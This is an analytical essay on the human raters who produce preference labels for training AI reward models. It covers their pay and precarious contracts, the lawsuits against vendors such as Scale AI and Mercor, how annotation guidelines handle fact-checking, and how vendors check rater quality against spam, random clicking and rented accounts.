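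The best recent figures for general raters' pay come from one episode in November 2025, when Mercor moved people from a Meta project that paid $21 an hour to a similar one that paid $16. Some of Outlier's British job ads offered less than the national minimum wage, which was then £12.21 an hour. In 2023, NPR reported that raters who worked for Google through Appen made $14 to $14.50 an hour. General raters are still common on Prolific, a British platform for data work, where experts make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS.

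The best figure for what contractors actually receive, as opposed to these advertised rates, comes from Mercor, which told reporters that it pays them more than $4 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts the number of contractors at 30,000, which works out to about $133 each per day. But 凤凰网 describes the 30,000 as the number of people who work on the platform in a week. In that case, if Mercor makes payments on all seven days, the average is about $930 a week, which would mean about nine hours of paid work at $100 an hour or more than 46 at $20 an hour. Mercor's total is not enough to determine which of these is closer to the truth, or how unevenly the money is spread.

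In the United States, $20 an hour is worth less to a contractor than to an employee, because contractors also pay the employer's share of payroll taxes and get no paid leave or health insurance.

### Projects that end without notice

The $21 project, Musen, had more than 5,000 workers at its peak, according to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. They analysed video content for platforms such as Instagram, and several said they had expected work until the end of the year. Mercor cited "project scope changes" in the email ending the project, which Business Insider saw. Soon afterwards, contractors received offers for the similar project at $16, a pay cut of 24%. One contractor, quoted in VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, called it "all very sudden". Mercor said some of the reported details were inaccurate,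 without specifying which, and stressed that its work is temporary and project-based.

Musen is the best-documented case because of the email and the number of people involved, but it was not unusual. A former content marketer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya started on a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote prompts and ideal answers. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor said it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the income for a deposit on a flat. The next offer, to evaluate conversations between users and a chatbot, arrived on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes to join the introductory call. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

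Her reaction was sensible for someone who did not know whether the work would still be there on Monday, but a rater at the end of such a session is less likely to notice a subtle error. Higher pay doesn't remove this pressure. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more, yet finds that even highly qualified workers are easily replaced. A short project at a high rate may even give people more reason to work long hours while it lasts.

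When many raters draw from a shared pool of tasks, a rater who takes 15 minutes over a comparison also risks finding that others have taken the rest. Outlier workers call the absence of tasks the "Empty Queue". One in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that notices of new tasks sometimes arrived at one in the morning and that everything was gone by the time the worker woke up. If the vendor reserves a fixed number of tasks for each person, this risk disappears, and extra care takes up only the rater's spare time.

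Limits on hours also make raters' income uncertain, or at least low. In 2023, Appen limited its Google raters to 29 hours a week, which kept them below the threshold for benefits. At $14.50 an hour, they could earn at most about $420 a week.

### Disputes over contractor status and unpaid time

In California, raters who are employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay and rest breaks, while independent contractors have none of these protections. Under the state's "ABC test", a company that treats a worker as a contractor must prove that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A vendor that sells human judgments will find the second condition hard to meet.

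*McKinney v. Scale AI* is the case that has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleges that Scale AI advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny pay for projects that exceeded their time limits, and that it required unpaid training. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) adds the allegation that workers had too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence, so the dispute concerned data quality as well as pay.

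Scale disputed the claims and settled before trial. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that the court gave preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund for people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. McKinney's lawyers had estimated that there were 10,000 to 20,000 workers, so each would get $625 to $1,250 before legal fees, or less if the final group is larger. Scale did not admit liability, and no court decided whether its raters were employees.

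In another complaint, Chloe Agape, who worked for Scale as a contractor and later as an employee, alleged in May 2025 that the company stopped paying once a task's allotted time had passed. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day* reports that the US Department of Labor dropped a federal wage-law investigation into Scale on the day she sued. The investigation had been open since at least August 2024. Gazetteer SF links the decision to looser enforcement under the Trump administration, so it is weak evidence of whether Scale complied. Scale told the outlet that its teams work hard to pay contributors fairly and that contributors' feedback is "overwhelmingly positive".

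Later the same month, a worker sued Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI and Meta, alleging that it misclassified workers as contractors (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). In *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, the plaintiff's lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm say that Surge required workers to train and learn each project without pay, and that workers had little or no control over deadlines or pay.

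In an earlier complaint, *Crowley v. Invisible Technologies Inc* (2023), AI data trainer Jordan Crowley alleged unpaid overtime and a fee for workers to access their own wages. The complaint's paragraphs on overtime give no dates or amounts, so they are weaker evidence than what workers told AlgorithmWatch about particular tasks.

Mercor pays by the hour but has still been sued over how it classifies workers. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports on *White v. Mercor.io Corporation*, a federal case filed in Texas in May 2026 that alleges Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people. In its guide, Mercor recommends contractor status because project lengths are unpredictable, and promises clients that it will handle the legal risk for them.

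Suppose raters were employees and a minimum wage of $15 an hour applied to the $3 task. A rater who took 15 minutes per task would earn $12 an hour in piece pay, and the vendor would have to add $3 an hour. Beyond 12 minutes per task, further checking would no longer lower the rater's hourly wage, and the vendor would bear the cost. The vendor would therefore have a stronger motive to replace raters who regularly took longer than 12 minutes.

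## What the instructions tell raters to check

Even raters who have time to check facts need to know whether the developer wants them to. They rely on the annotation guidelines, the written instructions for the task. Guidelines usually list and rank the qualities of a good answer, explain the rating scale, and cover ties, tasks to skip and the use of outside sources.

Instructions to raters can be very short. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is about a page long. Raters marked which answer they personally found more useful on a scale from 1 to 8, with no midpoint. If the topic was unfamiliar, they could do "some light research" or skip the task.

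### Which quality comes first

OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling data for the reward model, but to reverse that order when evaluating the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the evaluation because "this is what we really care about". OpenAI kept helpfulness first in training because the alternative meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, and a model that learned to refuse might also refuse harmless ones.

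The order in which the instructions rank the criteria can change which answer a rater prefers. Suppose one answer about a loan application is thorough but gives a wrong income limit, and another is thin but correct. A rater who notices the error could still prefer the thorough answer under the training order, but would normally prefer the correct one under the evaluation order. OpenAI trained the reward model only on labels made under the training order, so some of the model's tolerance for error came from the instructions rather than from careless raters.

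The evaluation instructions excerpted in the paper allow a rater to choose the less truthful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and the question is outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, the rater picks the one less likely to harm the user, or marks a tie if that is unclear.

To apply these rules, a rater has to know how truthful each answer is, but the excerpt contains no instruction to look anything up. Its examples of untruthfulness are a summary with invented details, which the rater can check against the source text, and a statement that Hillary Clinton has been in prison, which most raters would recognise as false. OpenAI stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the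 text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content.

NVIDIA also put helpfulness first for its HelpSteer3 raters, but defined it as overall quality, including accuracy. Correctness and completeness came next, then clarity. Length and complexity counted only when everything else was equal. Wang and colleagues told raters to weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. If the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets the date and city right.

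### Who asks for fact-checking

Anthropic's written instructions asked raters to check replies, but the company did not expect them to do much checking. In the conversations collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate set of conversations, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers deliberately kept the basic task light and let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that varied data and many opinions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

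A linked page had stricter, expanded instructions to fact-check specific claims and treat web links "with great suspicion", since the model had no internet access and often made up websites. Yet raters often preferred replies with dead links, which they could have found with a single click. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Pay may be part of the explanation. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned a fixed amount per task, which the researchers note "incentivized quicker conversations". They did not report whether their hourly raters caught more dead links, so the link to pay is a guess. Still, the episode shows that written instructions to check facts are poor evidence that raters did so.

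NVIDIA encouraged web searches but did not require them. Searching lowers the hourly pay of raters paid per task, so encouragement probably has less effect than a requirement would. NVIDIA also removed many of the tasks that most needed checking. Raters flagged requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and questions about events after July 2024, instead of rating them. Coding questions went only to raters with software experience. These rules protected the dataset from uninformed labels, but a reward model trained on it has to score medical answers using what it learned from other subjects.

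In 2023, Google let Bard raters rely on their current knowledge or a quick web search and, in guidelines that Alba quotes, told them they did not need "to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which Google classed as a minor error. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, was troubled that the chatbot got main facts wrong and worried about answers that only look accurate.

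The *Moonwalker* rule is defensible and resembles NVIDIA's rule about the Euro 2024 answers. A low standard is harder to defend for another example in Google's instructions, about the evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. OpenAI's evaluation instructions made an exception for medical advice, and NVIDIA excluded such advice. Alba does not mention a stricter rule for medical answers at Google.

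| Guidelines | First priority | Looking facts up | If the rater lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Helpfulness in training, truthfulness and harmlessness in evaluation | No instruction in the published excerpt | Best judgment; skip only if the task itself is very unclear |
| Anthropic, 2022 | The more helpful and honest reply | Requested for specific claims, but not expected | Raters choose their own topics |
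| Bard, 2023 | Not reported | Current knowledge or a quick search | Not reported |
| Lambert, 2023 | Personal usefulness | Light research on unfamiliar topics | Research or skip |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Overall helpfulness, including accuracy | Allowed and encouraged | Separate raters for code and other languages; no high-risk advice |

Guidelines also change during a project. Mercor, a vendor, advises clients in *Writing great instructions* to expect many unforeseen cases early on and to track clarifications in a spreadsheet, because new raters struggle to catch up if they exist only in a chat channel. OpenAI amended its instructions too. Two labels in one dataset may therefore follow different rules, even if the same rater produced both.

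### The change at GlobalLogic

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change to the rule on skipping tasks for GlobalLogic's raters, who evaluated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new ones told them not to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field. They could skip only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

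One contractor objected that skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the same two rules. Both articles rely on TechCrunch, so they aren't independent evidence. But TechCrunch had seen the internal guidance, and Google defended the new wording instead of denying it.

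Google's spokesperson, Shira McNamara, said that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well systems work. Google also told Engadget that the new rule need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were judging only the parts they understood. It pointed to FACTS Grounding, its new benchmark for factual accuracy. The benchmark tests whether an answer is faithful to material supplied with the question, so it would not detect a wrong dose that a chatbot gave without such material.

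The point about style is reasonable, since a person with no medical training can tell whether an answer is readable. The statement about algorithms is harder to interpret, because a company could train a reward model on the ratings and still call their effect on the chatbot indirect. If Google used these ratings only to measure Gemini's quality, uninformed ratings would distort that measurement but wouldn't affect Gemini's training.

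Another reason to limit skips, which Google did not give, is that if raters skip hard prompts, the developer gets few labels where its model is weakest. A rule against skipping prevents this, but the added labels come from raters who would otherwise have said they could not judge.

### What a single choice hides

If a rater must pick A or B, picking A can mean that A is right and B is wrong, that both are wrong but A reads better, or that the rater could not tell and guessed. The reward model gets the same label in all three cases.

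Developers have partly dealt with the case where both replies are bad. Anthropic asked raters to choose a button near the middle of the scale if both replies had serious problems, and then left out all comparisons with the weakest preference. NVIDIA let raters reject both replies only for egregious failures, where each scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. None of the scales described here has a button for "I could not tell". The nearest equivalent is to skip the task, where the rules allow it.

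Tie rules affect the labels too. NVIDIA's scale had no tie option, so Wang and colleagues told raters to slightly prefer the shorter answer if two seemed equal. This rule makes the labels on tied pairs all favor the shorter answer, whereas guesses would mostly cancel out, so the reward model can learn a mild preference for brevity. NVIDIA may have wanted that, but raters will also follow the rule when two answers seem equal only because they checked neither properly.

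Rating criteria separately gives more information but takes longer. NVIDIA's full guidelines, which cover more than the comparison itself, include a checkbox for incorrect information, so a rater can record that an answer is clear but wrong. The rater also explains both helpfulness scores in 50 to 250 words each and the final preference in 10 to 50, for a total of at least 110 words. Typing that minimum at 40 words a minute takes almost three minutes, about as long as the shortest deadline for Bard's raters.

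A rater's recorded answers do not show how the rater reached a judgment. An empty checkbox can mean that the rater found no error or never looked for one. Almost half of the short explanations in HelpSteer3, and 62% of those for science questions, contain a word associated with correctness, such as "accurate", but a rater can write that word without looking anything up. NVIDIA also told raters not to include the links they had used for fact-checking, which would have shown developers which claims raters had checked and against which sources.

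The best direct test of rating format is *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), a paper for the COMEDI workshop on disagreement in annotation. The researchers recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. Each student rated replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, compared the same replies in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Two students judged each item. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague to allow for personal interpretations of quality.

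| Agreement between two students | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference, including "no preference" | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |

When replies were rated separately, the researchers treated the one with the higher score as preferred. Neither format was clearly better, which is evidence against the common assumption that comparisons give more reliable data.

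Individual students were also inconsistent. Their preference was the same in both formats only 60% of the time. It reversed in 12% of cases, and in the other 28% they had a preference in only one format. The hard items also differed between formats, as only about a quarter of those that caused serious disagreement in one did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. That is plausible, but no student repeated a task in the same format, so some of the inconsistency may come simply from judging the same text twice.

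Students given the option chose "no preference" in 20% of comparisons. A forced choice would have turned each of these into a label for one side. The rate might be lower among commercial raters with detailed guidelines and higher among raters in a hurry.

### Two dosage answers under each skip rule

Suppose a user asks for the starting dose of a blood pressure drug, and the correct dose is 10 mg a day. Answer A gives 10 mg in one plain sentence. Answer B gives 100 mg, with neat headings and a reminder to take the tablet at the same time every day. The rater has no medical training and no time to look up the dose.

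Under the old GlobalLogic rule, the rater skips the task and adds no label to the reward model's training data. If the pair then goes to a nurse who knows the dose, the nurse labels A as better. If nobody qualified ever sees the pair, the reward model scores dosage answers based on what it learned from other pairs.

Under the new rule, the rater judges layout and clarity, chooses B and notes the lack of medical knowledge. But the standard training formula uses only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Unless the developer removes or gives less weight to labels with such a note, the reward model learns that B, which gives ten times the correct dose, is the better answer.

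Suppose 100 similar pairs each go to a different rater. Ten of the raters have medical knowledge, and nine of those ten choose the correct dose. The other 90 raters skip under the old rule and have to choose under the new one. The last column gives the score gap between the correct and the wrong answer that best fits the labels.

| Rule and behaviour of the 90 untrained raters | Labels for the correct dose | Labels for the wrong dose | Score gap |
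|---|---|---|---|
| They skip | 9 | 1 | +2.20 |
| They choose, and split evenly | 54 | 46 | +0.16 |
| They choose, and 70% prefer the better-presented wrong answer | 36 | 64 | −0.58 |

If the untrained raters' errors are random, the reward model still scores the correct dose slightly higher. If most of them prefer the same polished but wrong answers, the model ranks the wrong dose higher, and more labels of the same kind would not help. The old rule avoids this but leaves 90 labels missing, which matters if few raters have medical knowledge. Lambert's rule would be better than either in this case, because a rater can look up a standard dose in about a minute, if the time limit allows it.

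The new rule would also work well with a form that let raters score accuracy and presentation separately and leave accuracy blank. The 90 untrained raters would then supply useful judgments of presentation, and only the ten with medical knowledge would affect the accuracy score. Google's defence that raters judge only what they understand holds for such a form, but not for one that asks for a single overall preference.

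## How vendors check quality and how raters respond

When a rater submits a comparison, the vendor usually receives the choice, perhaps a sentence or two of explanation, and the time taken. The vendor can judge whether the rater took care by comparing the choice with a known answer, other raters' choices, an expert's choice, or the same rater's earlier choice. These checks are fairly good at catching raters who click at random, but much worse at catching those who read both answers, look nothing up and pick the one that sounds better.

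### Careful, or flipping a coin

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe a rater with a single number, e, which is the probability that the rater judges a pair carefully instead of flipping a coin. A careful rater chooses answer A with a probability close to 1 if A is clearly better and close to 0.5 if the two answers are hard to tell apart. The company cannot observe e. It sees only a sample of the rater's labels and has to base any quality-related pay on that sample. The researchers do not assume bad faith, since raters who are tired or lack expertise also guess.

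Suppose the vendor slips the same pair into a rater's queue twice, and the rater is careful or careless independently each time. With probability e² the rater is careful on both occasions. The two labels then match if both are A, which has probability p², or both are B, which has probability (1 − p)². In every other case at least one label is a coin flip, so the labels match half the time. Adding these up gives

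P(same label twice) = e²(p² + (1 − p)²) + (1 − e²) × 0.5 = 0.5 + e²(p² + (1 − p)² − 0.5)

With p = 0.9, a rater who is always careful gives the same label twice 82% of the time. A rater who is careful half the time does so 58% of the time, not far above the 50% for a rater who only guesses.

The paper's formula is 0.5 + e(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. This formula holds in effect only if a rater is careful both times or neither time. If an always-careful rater matches 82% of the time, the formula gives 66% for a rater who is careful half the time (e = 0.5). A vendor estimating e from a 66% match rate would get 0.5 with this formula, but about 0.7 with one that lets care vary from one occasion to the next.

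The table applies the first version to several checks, with p = 0.9 throughout and an expert who is always careful.

| Result of the check | Always careful | Careful half the time | Always guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One golden question right | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| At least 8 of 10 golden questions right | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| Same choice as the expert | 82% | 66% | 50% |
| Same choice as another rater of the same kind | 82% | 58% | 50% |
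| Same choice on a repeated pair | 82% | 58% | 50% |

### Golden questions

A golden question is a task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary ones. With only two golden questions, one in four raters who always guess would get both right. As the table shows, ten would catch most of these guessers, but more than a third of half-careful raters would still pass.

It is hard to find preference comparisons that have a known answer. One method is to reuse items on which people have already agreed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling interview quotes, took four test questions from examples with very high agreement in an earlier round.

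Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose two criteria for golden questions. The answer should be highly certain, because a vendor cannot tell careful raters from guessers on a question that splits careful people evenly. The question should also look like the rest of the work, so that raters treat it the same way. To find such questions, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. For the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of six datasets. They suggest having experts filter the candidates and using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can learn to exploit a small set.

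The researchers tested the second criterion on Prolific with 90 people, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions. These looked like the others for 45 people, but for the other 45 they included an instruction saying which response to select. Everyone received a fixed payment, plus a bonus of half that payment if they got both golden questions right. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs.

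| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from weaker ones somewhat better, as the researchers had predicted. But the gap between raters who passed and those who failed was only about four percentage points larger, less than a third of one answer per person on seven questions, and only some of the 45 raters in each group failed. The researchers also suggest that the ordinary-looking questions influenced behaviour more. The experiment can't establish that, because the raters who passed may have been more careful to begin with, and no group worked without a bonus for comparison.

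The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment did not test whether golden questions predict accuracy on hard pairs. This is a general weakness of the certainty criterion, because a rater who skims will usually get an obvious question right but will still miss a false claim in a 500-word answer about medication. If the reward model that picks the questions has learned to favour polished answers, raters may pass some golden questions by doing the same.

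### Other raters and experts

Agreement with other raters needs no known answer. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of such measures, gives as

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the careful raters in the first table have a kappa of 0.64 and the half-careful ones 0.16, so kappa detects random carelessness well. But James stresses that agreement shows consistency, not correctness, and that tight deadlines may raise agreement because people in a hurry fall back on superficial judgments.

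Suppose five raters compare a polished answer that gives the wrong dose with a plain answer that gives the right one. Four choose the polished answer without checking the dose. The fifth looks it up and chooses the plain answer. A vendor that scores raters by agreement would give the fifth rater the lowest score, and a rule like NVIDIA's, which keeps the three grades closest to one another, may discard that rater's grade.

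Expert review is the only one of these checks that can directly catch an error most raters share, such as missing a wrong dose, provided the expert looks up the dose. But it is expensive. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful 80% or 90% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 labels. A weekly review of someone who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean rechecking a few hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the rating, and would then have to decide how to check the experts' work.

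The number of inspections is high because most pairs in those three datasets are close calls. If the rater, when careful, and the expert each favour answer A with probability 0.9, the rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time when always careful and 66% when careful half the time. If both favour A with probability 0.6, the figures are 52% and 51%, and no affordable number of inspections can distinguish the two raters. The fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, required far fewer inspections.

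Reviewers also have an incentive to accept the labels they are given, because approving a label takes a click, while rejecting one may mean finding the error and explaining it. In a different task, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking tables filled in by an AI model had a weak tendency to underreport its errors to reduce their work.

### Repeated pairs

Liu and colleagues recommend showing raters some pairs twice. A careful rater should usually give the same verdict both times, even though two raters may legitimately disagree, so the vendor can check quality without an expert or a known correct answer. In their calculations, this method usually required checking fewer labels than expert review, especially when the answers in a pair were closely matched.

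The advantage depends on how consistent careful raters are when they repeat a choice. In their main pay simulations the researchers set δ at 0.02, meaning a careful rater reverses a choice once in 100 repeats. They report a similar pattern for larger values. But the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment reversed 12% of their preferences between two rating formats. Even allowing for the change of format, one reversal in 100 looks optimistic for long answers of similar quality.

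Mild carelessness also takes many repeats to detect. With the match rates in the first table, about 50 repeated pairs would distinguish an always-careful rater from a half-careful one, with roughly a 3% chance of error in each direction. If the second rater were careful 80% of the time, it would take about 200. For a rater who does 1,000 pairs a week, that adds a fifth more paid work that produces no labels for new pairs. A rater who remembers the first choice can also repeat it without reading anything.

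### Time tracking

The cheapest check for vendors is to record how long raters spend on each task. A very short time is good evidence of carelessness, since a rater who judges two 500-word answers in 40 seconds has not read them.

A normal completion time is much weaker evidence of how carefully a rater worked than a very short one. A rater who chooses at random and leaves the page open for four minutes records the same time as one who spends four minutes reading closely. If the time limit is too short for fact-checking, a rater who would like to check facts will also have almost the same timestamps as one who never does.

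Vendors use task times to detect guessing, but they also press raters who exceed the estimated time. A rater who wants to avoid attention for working too fast or too slowly therefore has reason to submit just under the estimate, even if the pair needs longer.

### Bonuses for measured quality

A vendor that measures quality can pay raters for it. Suppose a rater does 100 comparisons a week, and each careful one takes an extra five minutes, worth $1.50 at $18 an hour. An expert checks 50 of the labels, and the vendor pays a bonus for each percentage point of agreement. On clear pairs, where a careful rater and the expert would each choose A with probability 0.9, replacing one random guess with a careful comparison raises the expected agreement rate by 0.32 points. The bonus therefore has to be about $4.70 a point to cover the rater's time. At that rate, a rater who goes from being careful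 on half the comparisons to being careful on all of them raises expected agreement by 16 points and earns an extra $75, which just covers the extra time on those 50 comparisons.

Luck also affects the bonus. With 50 checked labels, the always-careful rater's agreement rate typically varies by about five points from week to week, which moves the bonus by roughly $25. On close pairs, where both would choose A with probability 0.6, one more careful comparison raises expected agreement by only 0.02 points, so the bonus would have to be $75 a point. Luck would then typically move it by more than $500 a week, which few raters would accept without considerable extra pay.

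Liu and colleagues study the loss from this luck more generally. They compare what the company gains when it relies on a sample of n checked labels with what it would gain if it could observe the rater's care directly. If pay rises linearly with measured quality, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the rater gets a single bonus for passing a threshold, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Checking 400 labels instead of 100 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a pass/fail bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can improve on the 1/n rate.

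The slower rate comes from how raters respond to the threshold. As the vendor checks more labels, luck has less effect on whether a rater passes, so the rater can safely aim only slightly above the pass mark. Under linear pay, by contrast, each further improvement earns the same amount wherever the rater starts.

These results assume that raters dislike uncertain income, that each further improvement in care takes at least as much effort as the one before, and that pay has upper and lower limits. They also assume that the number of tasks is fixed, that the checked labels are independent of one another, and that the rater can choose any level of care. If raters could choose only among a few levels, the shortfall under pass/fail bonuses would shrink much faster, at an exponential rate. If raters did not mind risk, a suitable linear bonus would leave no shortfall even with one checked label.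 The rates describe how the shortfall falls as checks accumulate, so they do not show which scheme is better for a vendor that checks 20 labels a week.

The fixed number of tasks is a strong assumption for raters on a piece rate, who can earn more by working faster.

### Effort that no check measures

A larger problem is that the model allows for only one kind of effort and one kind of carelessness, choosing at random. Real raters can also save time by picking the longer answer.

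Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer is right 70% of the time, but gives the same label to every repeated pair and agrees with every other rater who uses the same rule. The always-careful rater in the first table is right 90% of the time but scores only 82% on both the repeated-pair check and the agreement check. A vendor that ranked the two raters by consistency would put the less accurate one first. Golden questions would do better if they included enough pairs in which the shorter answer was right.

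The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If putting more effort into one task makes effort on another harder, a bigger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Teachers who are paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If workers would put some effort into the unmeasured task anyway, and that task is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it could measure the other task perfectly.

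Vendors measure whether raters match the golden answers, agree with colleagues, write plausible explanations and finish on time. Opening a cited source or running a piece of code isn't measured and takes time away from the work that is. A strong bonus for agreement gives raters a further reason not to search, because they might find an answer that colleagues won't choose.

This argument is consistent with the result in favour of linear pay, because the two start from different assumptions. In the model by Liu and colleagues, anything that raises the measured score also raises the quality of the labels. Whether that is true of real work depends on the checks. A vendor could measure some fact-checking by writing golden questions in which the more polished answer contains a false claim that a short search would expose. The correct choice would be certain, and the questions would look like ordinary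 tasks. But someone with the relevant knowledge would have to write them, because a reward model's confidence is a poor guide to where false claims are, and raters would need enough paid time to search.

### Random clicks and spam

It is not publicly known how many commercial preference raters click at random, but researchers who buy crowd work sometimes discard a large share of it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, and the researchers rejected the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. They had to pay all 41, so the cost rose from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate, though the student sample was too small for the difference in accuracy to be reliable. This was one small study of pronouns, so its 56% rejection rate is little guide to the rate at Scale AI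 or Mercor, but it illustrates how weak vetting can wipe out the savings from cheap labels.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who has trained models for several AI companies and admitted to paying "zero attention" and either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Given enough labels, random choices fail every check in the first table, whereas a rater who always picks the worst answer fails golden questions badly but is consistent on repeated pairs. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too, which is probably right if only one rater does it.

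The largest reported case concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to employ specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT models. A former manager of a task queue told Inc. that nobody verified degrees, that too few people were available to track down offenders, and that the team that allocated workers once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team. Many spammers still got paid, according to former contractors, and some returned after a ban by disguising their location.

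Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents and the former manager's account are good evidence that a lot of spam entered the system, but they do not show how much of it Google received or whether any was used to train a reward model. Bulba Experts also involved writing, and gibberish is easier to recognise in a paragraph than in a choice between A and B.

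Strict enforcement also produces errors. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes spreadsheets, first uncovered by Business Insider, in which Scale AI labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Some of those listed had been "mistakenly banned".

### Rented accounts

These checks build a record for an account, but the person using it can change. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. The trade exists because pay depends on location. A worker in Kenya who uses a Canadian's account can earn Canadian rates and split the money with the owner. One worker said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep 50%. Others responded to the reporters' advertisement, which offered 40%.

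One seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid $100 in all, but the seller asked for another $50 and never delivered the account. Some of this market is therefore fraud against would-be raters, and sellers' claims about its size are unreliable. Still, several workers supplied screenshots of their tasks, and one organiser complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

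Workers who rent accounts don't necessarily produce bad labels. The worker with the Canadian account said it was poor work that got accounts suspended, so he had a reason to take care. But a qualification test that the owner passed doesn't measure the ability of the person doing the rating, and removal is a weaker threat to someone who can buy or rent another account.

### Chatbots that do the rating

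The same report by Cox describes contractors on OpenAI projects who lost their jobs for using AI. One said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter and admitted using AI for "a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

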